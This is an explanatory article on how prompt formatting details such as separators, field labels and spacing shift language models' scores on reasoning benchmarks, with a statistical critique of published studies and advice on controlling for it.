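# How prompt formatting changes measured reasoning accuracy in language models, and how to control for it in capability evaluation

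## How a test prompt is put together, and what counts as formatting

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text, called the prompt, continues. To measure how well a model reasons, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. They turn each question into a prompt and report the share of questions the model gets right. The prompt format consists of the parts of the prompt that have no bearing on the question, such as line breaks, spaces, capital letters, labels like "Question:" and the marks that separate one part from the next. Changing the format alone can change the score.

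An evaluation harness is software that builds the prompts, runs the model and computes the score. It builds each prompt by inserting a question into a template. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular harness called lm-eval. Its template for one science test consists of the word "Question:", the question, a line break and the word "Answer:". Another team running the same test may have chosen different words or spacing.

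### Exemplars and chain of thought

A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a bare question with a second question. Testers therefore put a few solved examples, called exemplars, before the question. A prompt with no exemplars is zero-shot, and a prompt with five is 5-shot. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason for adding exemplars, which is that a short prompt alone leaves the intended task ambiguous.

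An exemplar can show only the answer, or it can also show the working. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced prompting with worked exemplars and called the written-out steps a chain of thought. Earlier teams had trained models to write such steps, but Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt. With eight worked exemplars before each question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models did not improve, and the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM went from 4.9% to 4.1%.

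Wei and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the reasoning or only from the extra text. Another Google model, LaMDA 137B, scored 6.5% with plain exemplars and 14.3% with chains of thought. It scored 6.4% when rows of dots replaced the reasoning and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, so the gain depended on having actual reasoning steps before the answer. The wording of the steps mattered less. Chains by two other writers gave 15.5% and 17.6%, and a terse version gave 11.1%, still well above the plain prompt. The team also varied the choice, order and number of exemplars, but the checks they list do not include line breaks or separators.

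### One prompt in two layouts

The following prompt holds two exemplars and a third problem for the model to solve.

```
Q: A box holds 6 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 4 pens. How many pens are left?
A: The boxes hold 3 * 6 = 18 pens. That leaves 18 - 4 = 14 pens. The answer is 14.

Q: Tom reads 12 pages on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many is that in all?
A: On Tuesday he reads 2 * 12 = 24 pages. In all he reads 12 + 24 = 36. The answer is 36.

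Q: A bus carries 40 people. 15 get off and 8 get on. How many are on the bus now?
A:
```

In a second layout, the problems, the working and the numbers stay the same.

```
QUESTION: A box holds 6 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 4 pens. How many pens are left?
ANSWER:
The boxes hold 3 * 6 = 18 pens.
That leaves 18 - 4 = 14 pens.
The answer is 14.
###
QUESTION: Tom reads 12 pages on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many is that in all?
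ANSWER:
On Tuesday he reads 2 * 12 = 24 pages.
In all he reads 12 + 24 = 36.
The answer is 36.
###
QUESTION: A bus carries 40 people. 15 get off and 8 get on. How many are on the bus now?
ANSWER:
```

The two differ in four places, and each place has a name.

| Term | What it does | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field label | marks a part of the prompt | "Q:", "A:" | "QUESTION:", "ANSWER:" |
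| Step separator | stands between reasoning steps inside one exemplar | a space | a line break |
| Exemplar separator | stands between one exemplar and the next | a blank line | a line with three hash signs |
| Target delimiter | stands between the last label and the answer | a space | a line break |

A multiple-choice question also has option labels. The options for the bus problem could appear on one line as "(A) 25 (B) 33 (C) 47 (D) 63", or on four lines numbered "1." to "4.".

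Chat models add another layer of formatting called the chat template, the fixed markers that surrounded every user and model turn during training. The tester has to decide whether to apply it. If it is applied, all the exemplars can go into a single user turn, or each can be a separate exchange, with the problem as a user turn and the solution as a model turn.

Published prompts differ by about as much as these two layouts do. The exemplars of Wei and colleagues use "Q:" and "A:" and run the steps together in a paragraph. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, prints sample solutions with one step on each line and "Final Answer:" at the end. The layout of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, also varies. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) labels the options "(A)",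 "(B)" and so on, and ends the prompt with "Answer:" and a space. The lm-eval version that Biderman and colleagues reproduce puts each option on its own line, uses labels like "A.", and omits the final space.

### From characters to tokens

That last space matters because a model works on tokens rather than characters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "B" with a space in front and "B" without one are different tokens. From the sequence so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

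If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the natural next token is " B", with the space included. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model has to continue with "B" alone, and this way of splitting the text may have been rare in its training data. Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenizing the prompt and answer separately can produce different tokens from tokenizing the joined text. To handle this, their harness moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

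### Two ways to compute a score

Under log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The harness joins the prompt *x* to one answer option *y*, runs the model over the joined text and reads off the probability of each token in the option. Then it adds up the logarithms:

log P(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

It does this for every option, and the option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

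This rule penalizes long options, since every further token lowers the total. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.10, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The totals are −2.30 and −2.41, so the short option scores higher. If each total is divided by its number of tokens, the long option scores higher, at −0.80 against −2.30. Some testers divide by characters or bytes instead, or subtract the log-probability that the option has without the question. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same prompt, depending on the scoring rule.

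The tester also decides which strings to compare. Qian and colleagues distinguish three set-ups. In the cloze formulation, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness scores each full answer text as a continuation. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the harness compares only the letters. A hybrid lists the options and scores their full texts. This choice can change scores substantially. When Biderman and colleagues ran the science test ARC-Challenge without exemplars, the open model Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the cloze formulation and 72.4% with letters. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, dropped from 38.0% to 26.6% with letters, which is close to guessing. The error margins were under 3 points, so neither gap is noise. Biderman and colleagues concluded from GPT-NeoX's outputs that it was failing to follow the lettered format on questions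 it could often answer in the cloze formulation.

In generation scoring, the model writes a response, often by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. A program then searches the response for the answer, such as the number after "The answer is", and compares it with the answer key. The parse rate is the share of responses from which the program can extract an answer. A low parse rate can make a model look worse at arithmetic than it is.

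The choice of method depends largely on the model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, while matching the written answer is standard for models with further training. Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial interfaces do not reveal the probabilities, so testers can only score generated answers. Chain of thought also favors generation, because the model has to write its steps before it answers.

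### Formatting or rewording

The cloze and lettered prompts show the model different information, so they differ in more than formatting. The line is harder to draw for smaller changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, drew it strictly, with a formal grammar of formats. They allow changes to separators, spacing, the letter case of a label and the numbering of options, but they do not allow a synonym for the label. Under their rule, "Answer:" and "ANSWER:" are equivalent formats, while swapping "Passage:" for "Text:" is a rewording. Changing "Q:" to "QUESTION:" in the layouts above would also fall outside the rule. Most testers would still call that formatting, since the label tells the model nothing about the problem, but the strict rule prevents anyone from attributing a score change to the meaning of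 a word.

One prompt may label its options with letters, as in "(A)", and another with numbers, as in "1." Sclar and colleagues treat option numbering as formatting, and they adjust the instruction to refer to the labels in use. The published ARC questions already mix letters and numbers. Most of the examples printed in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) run from (A) to (D), but one about the circulatory system runs from (1) to (4). But when the harness scores only the label, changing the label also changes what the model must produce, and in an arithmetic test a numeric label appears next to other numbers. It still seems fair to call the change formatting as long as the option texts and their order stay the same, and the instruction, exemplars and answer key all change to match the labels.

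A request for JSON output is an instruction that gives the model an extra task and can change the order of its work. JSON is a notation that stores data in named fields between braces, and testers like it because a program can read it reliably. If the "answer" field comes before the "reasoning" field, the model gives its answer before writing any reasoning steps, the same order that brought LaMDA back down to 6.1%. So a score change after a JSON request is weak evidence about formatting in the narrow sense. Some systems skip the request and instead restrict which tokens the model can choose, so that the output fits a set pattern. This changes how the model generates text and can leave the prompt unchanged.

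None of the narrow changes would trouble a human reader. A pupil who gets the bus problem with "Q:" on one sheet and "QUESTION:" on another will write 33 both times. But a model might score 60% in the first layout and 52% in the second, even though the problems are no harder and its training is the same. The spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest across a set of formats, is then 8 points, and the tester can't tell from the two scores alone which one to report. Reporting the higher score makes sense if the aim is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance. It makes less sense if a rival model was tested in only one format. The cause of the gap is also unclear from the scores. The model may have reasoned worse in the second layout, the program may have missed some of its answers, or the gap may be partly luck.

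### Five benchmarks

Five tests recur in the research on format. GSM8K contains about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and have numerical answers. AQuA consists of algebra problems in the style of graduate admission exams, with five options each. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), which introduced AQuA, supplies a written solution with every problem. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with 12,247 five-option questions, which Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write for *CommonsenseQA*. People answered 88.9% of a sample correctly. ARC-Challenge is the hard part of a collection of school science questions. Clark and colleagues kept only the questions that two simple algorithms, one based on text search and one on word association, both got wrong. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional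 law.

The sizes differ a lot, and size affects how much of a score change could be due to chance. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). The last column gives the resulting 95% margin of error at a score of 50%.

| Benchmark | Options | Test questions | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 1,319 | ±2.7 |
| AQuA | 5 | 254 | ±6.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | about 1,200 | ±2.8 |
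| ARC-Challenge | mostly 4 | 1,172 | ±2.9 |
| MMLU | 4 | 14,079 | ±0.8 |

The AQuA figure comes from Wei and colleagues; *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* gives 250. The CommonsenseQA test set is not public, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes, so researchers commonly use the validation set, which is about as large.

Leading models have largely saturated these tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and its scores no longer reliably separate them. It found signs of this in 29 of 60 benchmarks. In 2020, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at roughly 89.8%. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that frontier models now consistently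 score above 90%. Some developers no longer report MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists none for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it cautions that developers may omit scores for other reasons.

Older tests are still used for smaller models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares open models on ARC-Challenge in several configurations, with and without written reasoning. A test for studying format needs agreed answers and enough questions for an experimenter to measure how the score changes when a separator is changed and the questions stay the same. It doesn't need to rank the best models. Models that score between chance and the ceiling suit this best, because their scores can rise or fall.

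## Laying out exemplars for arithmetic and commonsense reasoning

Most later work on chain of thought reused the eight arithmetic exemplars that Wei and colleagues wrote by hand, as Fu, Peng and colleagues noted in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022). Anyone who reuses them still has to choose an exemplar separator, a step separator and field labels. Two teams have varied these choices on reasoning tests, and each saw scores change by a few points, a difference that is hard to interpret.

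### Separators after each exemplar

In *Can Separators Improve Chain-of-Thought Prompting?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) kept Wei and colleagues' exemplars and added a separator after each one. They took the idea from psychology. People can hold only a few chunks of information in memory at once, and line breaks help a reader see where one chunk ends. Park and colleagues suspected that a dense block of exemplars might similarly overload a language model.

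The study tested five separators: three newlines, three hash signs, three asterisks, and the HTML line-break tags `<br>` and `<br/>`. A sixth prompt used all five in turn. The prompts held eight exemplars for GSM8K, four for AQuA and seven for CommonsenseQA. The main experiment ran every prompt three times on the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the variation between runs after the ± sign.

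| Added after each exemplar | GSM8K | AQuA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4 ± 0.17 | 46.5 ± 0.82 | 76.5 ± 0.14 |
| Three newlines | 71.7 ± 0.26 | 49.3 ± 0.19 | 77.4 ± 0.16 |
| Three hash signs | 70.6 ± 0.09 | 47.1 ± 0.33 | 76.9 ± 0.08 |
| Three asterisks | 70.9 ± 0.14 | 46.3 ± 0.78 | 76.7 ± 0.24 |
| HTML tag without slash | 71.6 ± 0.29 | 46.6 ± 1.10 | 76.9 ± 0.08 |
| HTML tag with slash | 70.0 ± 0.43 | 45.8 ± 0.94 | 76.5 ± 0.24 |
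| All five in turn | 71.3 ± 0.42 | 47.6 ± 0.52 | 76.9 ± 0.14 |

The three-newline separator scored highest on every benchmark, with gains of 1.3, 2.8 and 0.9 points. The other separators mostly stayed within half a point of the plain prompt, except for the HTML tag without a slash, which nearly matched three newlines on GSM8K.

The results for the two HTML tags do not fit the memory explanation well. The tags mean the same thing and mark the end of an exemplar equally clearly, so if the benefit came from clear boundaries, they should have helped equally. But their GSM8K scores differ by 1.6 points, more than the gain from three newlines. Either the model treats the two strings differently for a reason unrelated to boundaries, or differences of this size can arise by chance.

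The exact format of the plain prompt is also unclear. Park and colleagues describe it as having no separators, but something must separate its exemplars. In their appendix, each new "Q:" begins on the line below the previous answer, which suggests a single line break. However, the printed prompts don't reliably show the exact characters, because the team left out some line breaks to save space. The printed CommonsenseQA prompt also lacks the three newlines after its second exemplar, which may be a typesetting error. Park and colleagues say the complete prompts are in a public code repository, and anyone repeating the experiment should copy the baseline from there.

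### Separators between sentences

Park and colleagues also varied the number and placement of newlines. In one set of prompts, the newlines came after each exemplar, and in the other they came between the sentences of the reasoning, where they separated the steps.

| Newlines added | Position | GSM8K | AQuA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.4 | 46.5 | 76.5 |
| One | after exemplars | 71.0 | 46.0 | 77.5 |
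| Two | after exemplars | 70.5 | 47.6 | 77.0 |
| Three | after exemplars | 71.7 | 49.3 | 77.4 |
| One | between sentences | 69.9 | 44.5 | 75.9 |
| Two | between sentences | 70.2 | 44.2 | 74.5 |
| Three | between sentences | 70.8 | 45.8 | 75.2 |

Newlines between sentences lowered eight of the nine scores. With the same number of newlines, the prompt with breaks after exemplars scored higher than the prompt with breaks between sentences on all three benchmarks, but it did not beat the plain prompt as consistently. Adding more newlines after the exemplars did not reliably help, since only the AQuA score rose steadily from one newline to three.

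Park and colleagues suggest that the position of the breaks matters because, with breaks only between sentences, the last sentence of one answer runs straight into the next question, so the two look like a unit. That seems plausible, but it means the experiment both put breaks inside the reasoning and made the boundary between exemplars weaker than the boundaries within them. A cleaner test of step separators would keep a strong break between exemplars throughout.

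If the plain prompt had a single line break between exemplars, then adding one newline produces a blank line, which many prompts already have. For testers who already use blank lines, the relevant comparison is with that layout, over which three newlines gained 0.7 points on GSM8K and 3.3 on AQuA, and lost 0.1 on CommonsenseQA.

### What the ± leaves out

Park and colleagues concluded that separators significantly improve reasoning. The 2.8-point difference is several times the variation between runs on AQuA, which the ± values show is small. But those values come from rerunning the model on the same questions, so they don't measure how the result would change with other questions.

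Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error by imagining that the benchmark's questions are a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. A model's score on question *i* is then

*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many runs and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of one run. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the benchmark score is

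Var(score) = ( Var(*x*) + E[*σ*ᵢ²] / *K* ) / *n*

where *σ*ᵢ² is the variance of *ε*ᵢ. More runs shrink only the second term. The first depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the only way to reduce its effect is to use more questions. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, three runs remove four ninths of the variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

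Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two components data noise and prediction noise, and criticizes evaluations that report only the variation between runs. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, so that the rerun error is zero, the second model is not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

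On AQuA, a gain of 2.8 points is about 7 questions out of 254. The standard error of a score of 46.5% is √(0.465 × 0.535 / 254), or 3.1 points. When two scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 4.4 points here. The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives the following.

| Benchmark | Gain, in points | Gain, in questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference, separate questions |
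|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 17 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| AQuA | 2.8 | 7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.9 | 11 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

These figures treat each score as a single run. Averaging three runs lowers them only slightly because the runs differed little. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if it reaches about two standard errors, and none of these gains reaches one.

Wang notes that someone who cares only about a fixed set of questions, such as a published driving test, can ignore data noise. On these 254 algebra problems, three newlines very probably raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score, so a tester who publishes an AQuA result should state which separator the prompt used. Anyone claiming that newlines help the model reason beyond these problems has to account for the choice of questions.

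### Counting the questions that flip

The standard errors in the last column overstate the uncertainty in comparing the two prompts, because both prompts were tested on the same questions. A hard problem is likely to be hard under either layout, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are compared. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference between the two scores on each question and computes the standard error from those differences.

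When every answer is right or wrong, the calculation is simple. The tester lines up the two sets of results and sets aside every question with the same outcome under both prompts. The remaining questions have flipped. Let *b* be the number that went from wrong to right with the new separator, and *c* the number that went from right to wrong. The gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

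SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

A sign test uses the same two counts. If the separator made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

A net gain of 7 questions on AQuA could come from very different numbers of flips.

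| Questions that flipped | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Standard error, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| 27 | 17 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 63 | 35 | 28 | 3.1 | 0.45 |

So with a single run of each prompt, the gain is significant only if at most 9 of the 254 questions changed outcome. Park and colleagues' tables give only total scores, which are consistent with every row.

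Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For AQuA that is 3.1 points, which implies roughly 63 flips (questions answered correctly under only one of the two prompts). Two prompts given to the same model probably agree more often than two different models do, so 63 is likely too high.

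The other estimate uses the ± values. Suppose the model answers question *i* correctly with probability *p*ᵢ. The number of correct answers in a run then has variance Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and two runs of the same prompt disagree on twice that many questions on average. If the ± values are standard deviations, their average over the seven AQuA prompts in the main experiment implies that two runs of an unchanged prompt would disagree on about 7 questions. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three runs per prompt. Still, if rerunning the model flips about 7 questions, the separator could have added hardly any harmful flips without pushing the total above 9.

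The case for Park and colleagues looks stronger when the three benchmarks are combined. Three newlines gave about 35 more correct answers out of 2,794. That is about 1.5 standard errors under Wang's rule of thumb, which is not significant. It would be significant if fewer than about 320 answers (roughly 11%) changed between right and wrong from one prompt to the other, which could well be true for one model under two similar prompts. Three newlines also came first among the five separators on all three benchmarks. If the separators were equally good, the same one would come first on all three by chance in only about 1 experiment in 25.

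However, the team compared several separators and then highlighted the one that scored best, and a score selected this way tends to be partly luck. A new test with the separator chosen in advance would avoid this problem. The gain may be real, but it is small and unproven.

Such a test would need more questions than AQuA has. An 80% chance of detecting a true 2.8-point gain requires about 1,000 questions if 10% of them flip, and about 2,500 if 25% do. With three runs per prompt, a tester would average the results for each question and apply Miller's paired formula to the averages, because the coin-toss test assumes a single outcome per question.

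### A larger gain on GPT-4-turbo

Park and colleagues also tested three other models with the plain prompt and with prompts that used three newlines or three hash signs as separators. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4 showed small or mixed changes. On AQuA, Llama-2-7B scored 19.3% with all three prompts, which is about what guessing would give, so we can learn little about separators from this result.

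The team also proposed that separators help most on hard tasks, because AQuA had the lowest scores and the largest gains. But Llama-2-7B scored very low on AQuA, and separators didn't improve its score. AQuA is by far the smallest of the three benchmarks, so chance alone would tend to produce the largest swings there.

The striking case is GPT-4-turbo, whose GSM8K score rose from 63.0% to 68.1% with three newlines, a gain of about 67 questions. Even under the conservative assumption that the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the gain is 2.8 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

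The scores themselves look wrong, however, because school arithmetic should not have been that difficult for GPT-4-turbo. The older GPT-4 scored 89.4% on the same benchmark. On AQuA, GPT-4-turbo scored 31.4% with the plain prompt, well below the 46.5% of the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A likely reason is that Park and colleagues limited the outputs of these three models to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. The solutions in the exemplars are only a few short sentences long, so they fit easily. A chat model that restates the problem and explains every step can reach the limit before it gives an answer. The scoring program then marks the question wrong or takes a number from the middle of the working as the answer. This would happen more often with longer algebra problems, which fits the very low AQuA score.

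If so, the separators may have made the breaks clearer and led GPT-4-turbo to imitate the exemplars' short style, so that more of its answers fitted within 128 tokens. The gain would then reflect shorter answers rather than better reasoning. This is an inference from the scores and the token limit. A tester could check it by raising the limit to a thousand tokens, running both prompts again, and counting how many outputs stop before giving an answer. If the gap between the prompts closes, the separators were changing the length of the answers.

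### Step separators and labels

Fu and colleagues studied which exemplars work best and proposed choosing the ones with the most reasoning steps. Their complex exemplars for GSM8K averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 in the set that Wei and colleagues wrote by hand. On the GSM8K test questions, the complex exemplars raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 61.0% to 66.6%.

Since the prompt's layout might have produced such a gain, they repeated the comparison with four step separators: the line break they had been using, a period, a semicolon, and an explicit "step" with its number before each step. They used 200 validation questions each from GSM8K and MathQA, another set of math word problems.

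| Exemplars | Newline | Period | Semicolon | Numbered "step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, complex | 58.5 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K, simple | 43.0 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| MathQA, complex | 42.5 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 36.0 |
| MathQA, simple | 34.0 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 33.5 |

With complex exemplars on GSM8K, the best and worst separators differed by 6.5 points, or 13 questions out of 200. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. By the sign test, a 13-question difference is significant only if no more than about 37 answers changed between right and wrong when the separator changed. Here too, comparing the best and worst of several scores exaggerates the difference.

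The newline also had an advantage, because Fu and colleagues defined a step as a line of text and had built their prompts that way before comparing newlines with three other separators. Even so, the semicolon scored highest with simple exemplars on MathQA. The table does not support a general rule that newlines are the best step separator.

Simple exemplars on GSM8K had a spread of only 2.5 points, possibly because they contain fewer steps and so fewer separators to change. With eight exemplars of nine steps each, changing the separator alters the prompt in dozens of places. The smaller spread could also be due to chance.

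The comparison that interested Fu and colleagues, between complex and simple exemplars, gave a much clearer result. On GSM8K, complex exemplars beat simple ones with every step separator, by 10.0 to 15.5 points. Each of those gaps would be about two standard errors or more even if the two scores came from separate questions. Complex exemplars also beat simple ones with every separator on MathQA, but with semicolons or numbered steps the lead was only 2.5 points, or 5 questions. A researcher who had tested only one of those two layouts could reasonably have doubted that complexity helps on MathQA.

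This design is useful for testing prompting methods. Fu and colleagues could show that their method's advantage on GSM8K did not come from a single favorable layout, although its exact accuracy depended on the separator.

They also changed a field label, which is among the edits they list as raising their GSM8K validation accuracy. Accuracy was 43.5% with the original exemplars, 48.5% after adding the phrase "Let's think step by step", 54.0% after switching to complex exemplars, and 58.0% after replacing "Q:" with "Question:".

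Changing the label added 4.0 points, while the paper's proposed method had added 5.5. On 200 questions, 4.0 points is 8 questions, which would be significant under a sign test only if no more than 12 questions flipped between right and wrong. The label effect may therefore be smaller than it looks, or absent. Its effect on the original exemplars is also unknown, because the label was changed last in this list, and in a second list, for majority votes over many answers, it was changed in the same step as adding "Let's think step by step".

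Cost was one reason for the small sample. Fu and colleagues report that one pass over 200 questions cost $6 to $8 when the model wrote one answer to each, and $12 to $24 when it wrote 50. Developing a prompt on a small set makes sense at that price, but it is a mistake to attribute the 4-point difference to the word "Question" itself.

### Exemplars on newer models

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and exemplars themselves matter less for newer ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested chat versions of open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of math problems. It compared prompts without exemplars to prompts with exemplars chosen by several methods, including Fu and colleagues' method of choosing the most complex ones. All the prompts included an instruction to reason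 step by step.

For the stronger models, exemplars rarely helped. Four or six complex exemplars gave two Qwen2.5 models a lead of only about 0.2 points, or 3 questions, on GSM8K. Older models such as Llama-2-7B still gained clearly, so Cheng and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier results. They think exemplars rarely help recent models because these models have already learned to reason through such problems.

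They also damaged the exemplars on purpose. In one version they replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", and accuracy barely fell in most settings. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, sometimes did slightly better with the damaged exemplars. If a model can do without half of an exemplar's text, its reasoning seems unlikely to depend on the line breaks around that text.

Layout could still affect the score by changing how a model presents its final answer. Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars do influence this presentation, and some scoring programs count an answer only if it is presented in a certain way. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that the choice of separator makes a large difference to the scores of newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on multiple-choice tests, including CommonsenseQA.

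The format of exemplars can also change the conclusion of a study on another subject. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark from 100 GSM8K problems, with 50 variants of each that use new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did worse on the variants, and took this as a sign that the models lacked real reasoning ability. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 open models with a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each original problem, and found a significant change in only 8 of them.

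They then gave those 8 models four other prompts, each with the same eight example problems but differently written solutions. One divided every solution into sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution". Another reworded the steps without adding headings, and two presented the solutions as Python code. For 5 of the 8 models, the change was no longer significant under any of the four prompts.

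These prompts changed wording as well as layout, and the code prompts also used a Python interpreter for the arithmetic. A result that is no longer significant may have shrunk only a little. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the change remained significant with both prompts that kept the solutions in ordinary language. Phi-3.5-mini, also from Microsoft, had a significant result with only one of the new prompts (p = 0.0495).

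Długosz and colleagues relate their findings to a 2024 re-evaluation by Vaugrante and colleagues of several advanced prompting techniques, most of which showed no statistically significant advantage over the simpler prompts they were meant to improve on. Given that result, a report of a 7-question gain from a few line breaks should include which questions changed.

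## Characters and spaces in multiple-choice prompts

In a multiple-choice test with log-likelihood scoring, the model writes no reasoning, and its score depends on the probabilities of a few short strings, usually the option letters. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, by Su, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, reports that on MMLU scored this way, accuracy with the best and worst exemplar separators differed by 16 points for the least sensitive model and 46 points for the most sensitive. MMLU's margin of error is under one point, so noise doesn't explain these gaps. But the prompts were unusual in ways that seem to have lowered most of the scores, so a tester with an ordinary prompt may well see smaller changes.

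### Thirty separators

Su and colleagues kept the questions and exemplars the same and compared 30 single-character separators, which were the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols such as "!", "#" and "&". Their open models were the chat versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They ran these models in lm-eval with the chat template on and put the exemplars and the final question in one user message, because a person who pastes examples into a chatbot would do the same.

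The short prompt below follows this style, with "#" as the separator. Its questions are invented, and it omits the opening line that names the subject in real MMLU prompts.

```
Which planet is closest to the sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Earth
D. Mars
Answer:B#Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Helium
Answer:
```

Only the "#" separates the first answer from the second question, and there is no space between "Answer:" and the letter. Some separators also seem to take on a meaning here. A closing parenthesis produces "B)Which gas", which looks like an option label followed by its text. A question mark produces "B?", which makes the first answer look uncertain.

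The table gives the spread across the 30 separators, in points.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The "±23%" effect on MMLU in the paper's abstract is the spread between two scores, not 23 points in either direction. It matches the result for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 65.0% with "!" and 41.5% with "#". The appendix lists a lower score for that model, 40.1% with the dollar sign, so its spread should be about 25 points.

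A spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so a single separator can account for most of it. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% with the question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with the other 29 separators. Without the question mark, the spread would fall from 16.4 points to 2.4. On ARC-Challenge, the outlier was the best separator, the line break, which gave 69.7%, while no other separator gave more than 61.8%. Replacing the line break with a symbol would lower Gemma's accuracy there by about 8 points, but the choice of symbol would make little difference.

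The MMLU scores varied more. Even without its two best separators and its worst one, Gemma's scores ranged from 34.8% to 49.4%. Su and colleagues also found large swings in every broad subject area of MMLU, from history to mathematics, and report that the choice of separator can rank any of the three smaller models first.

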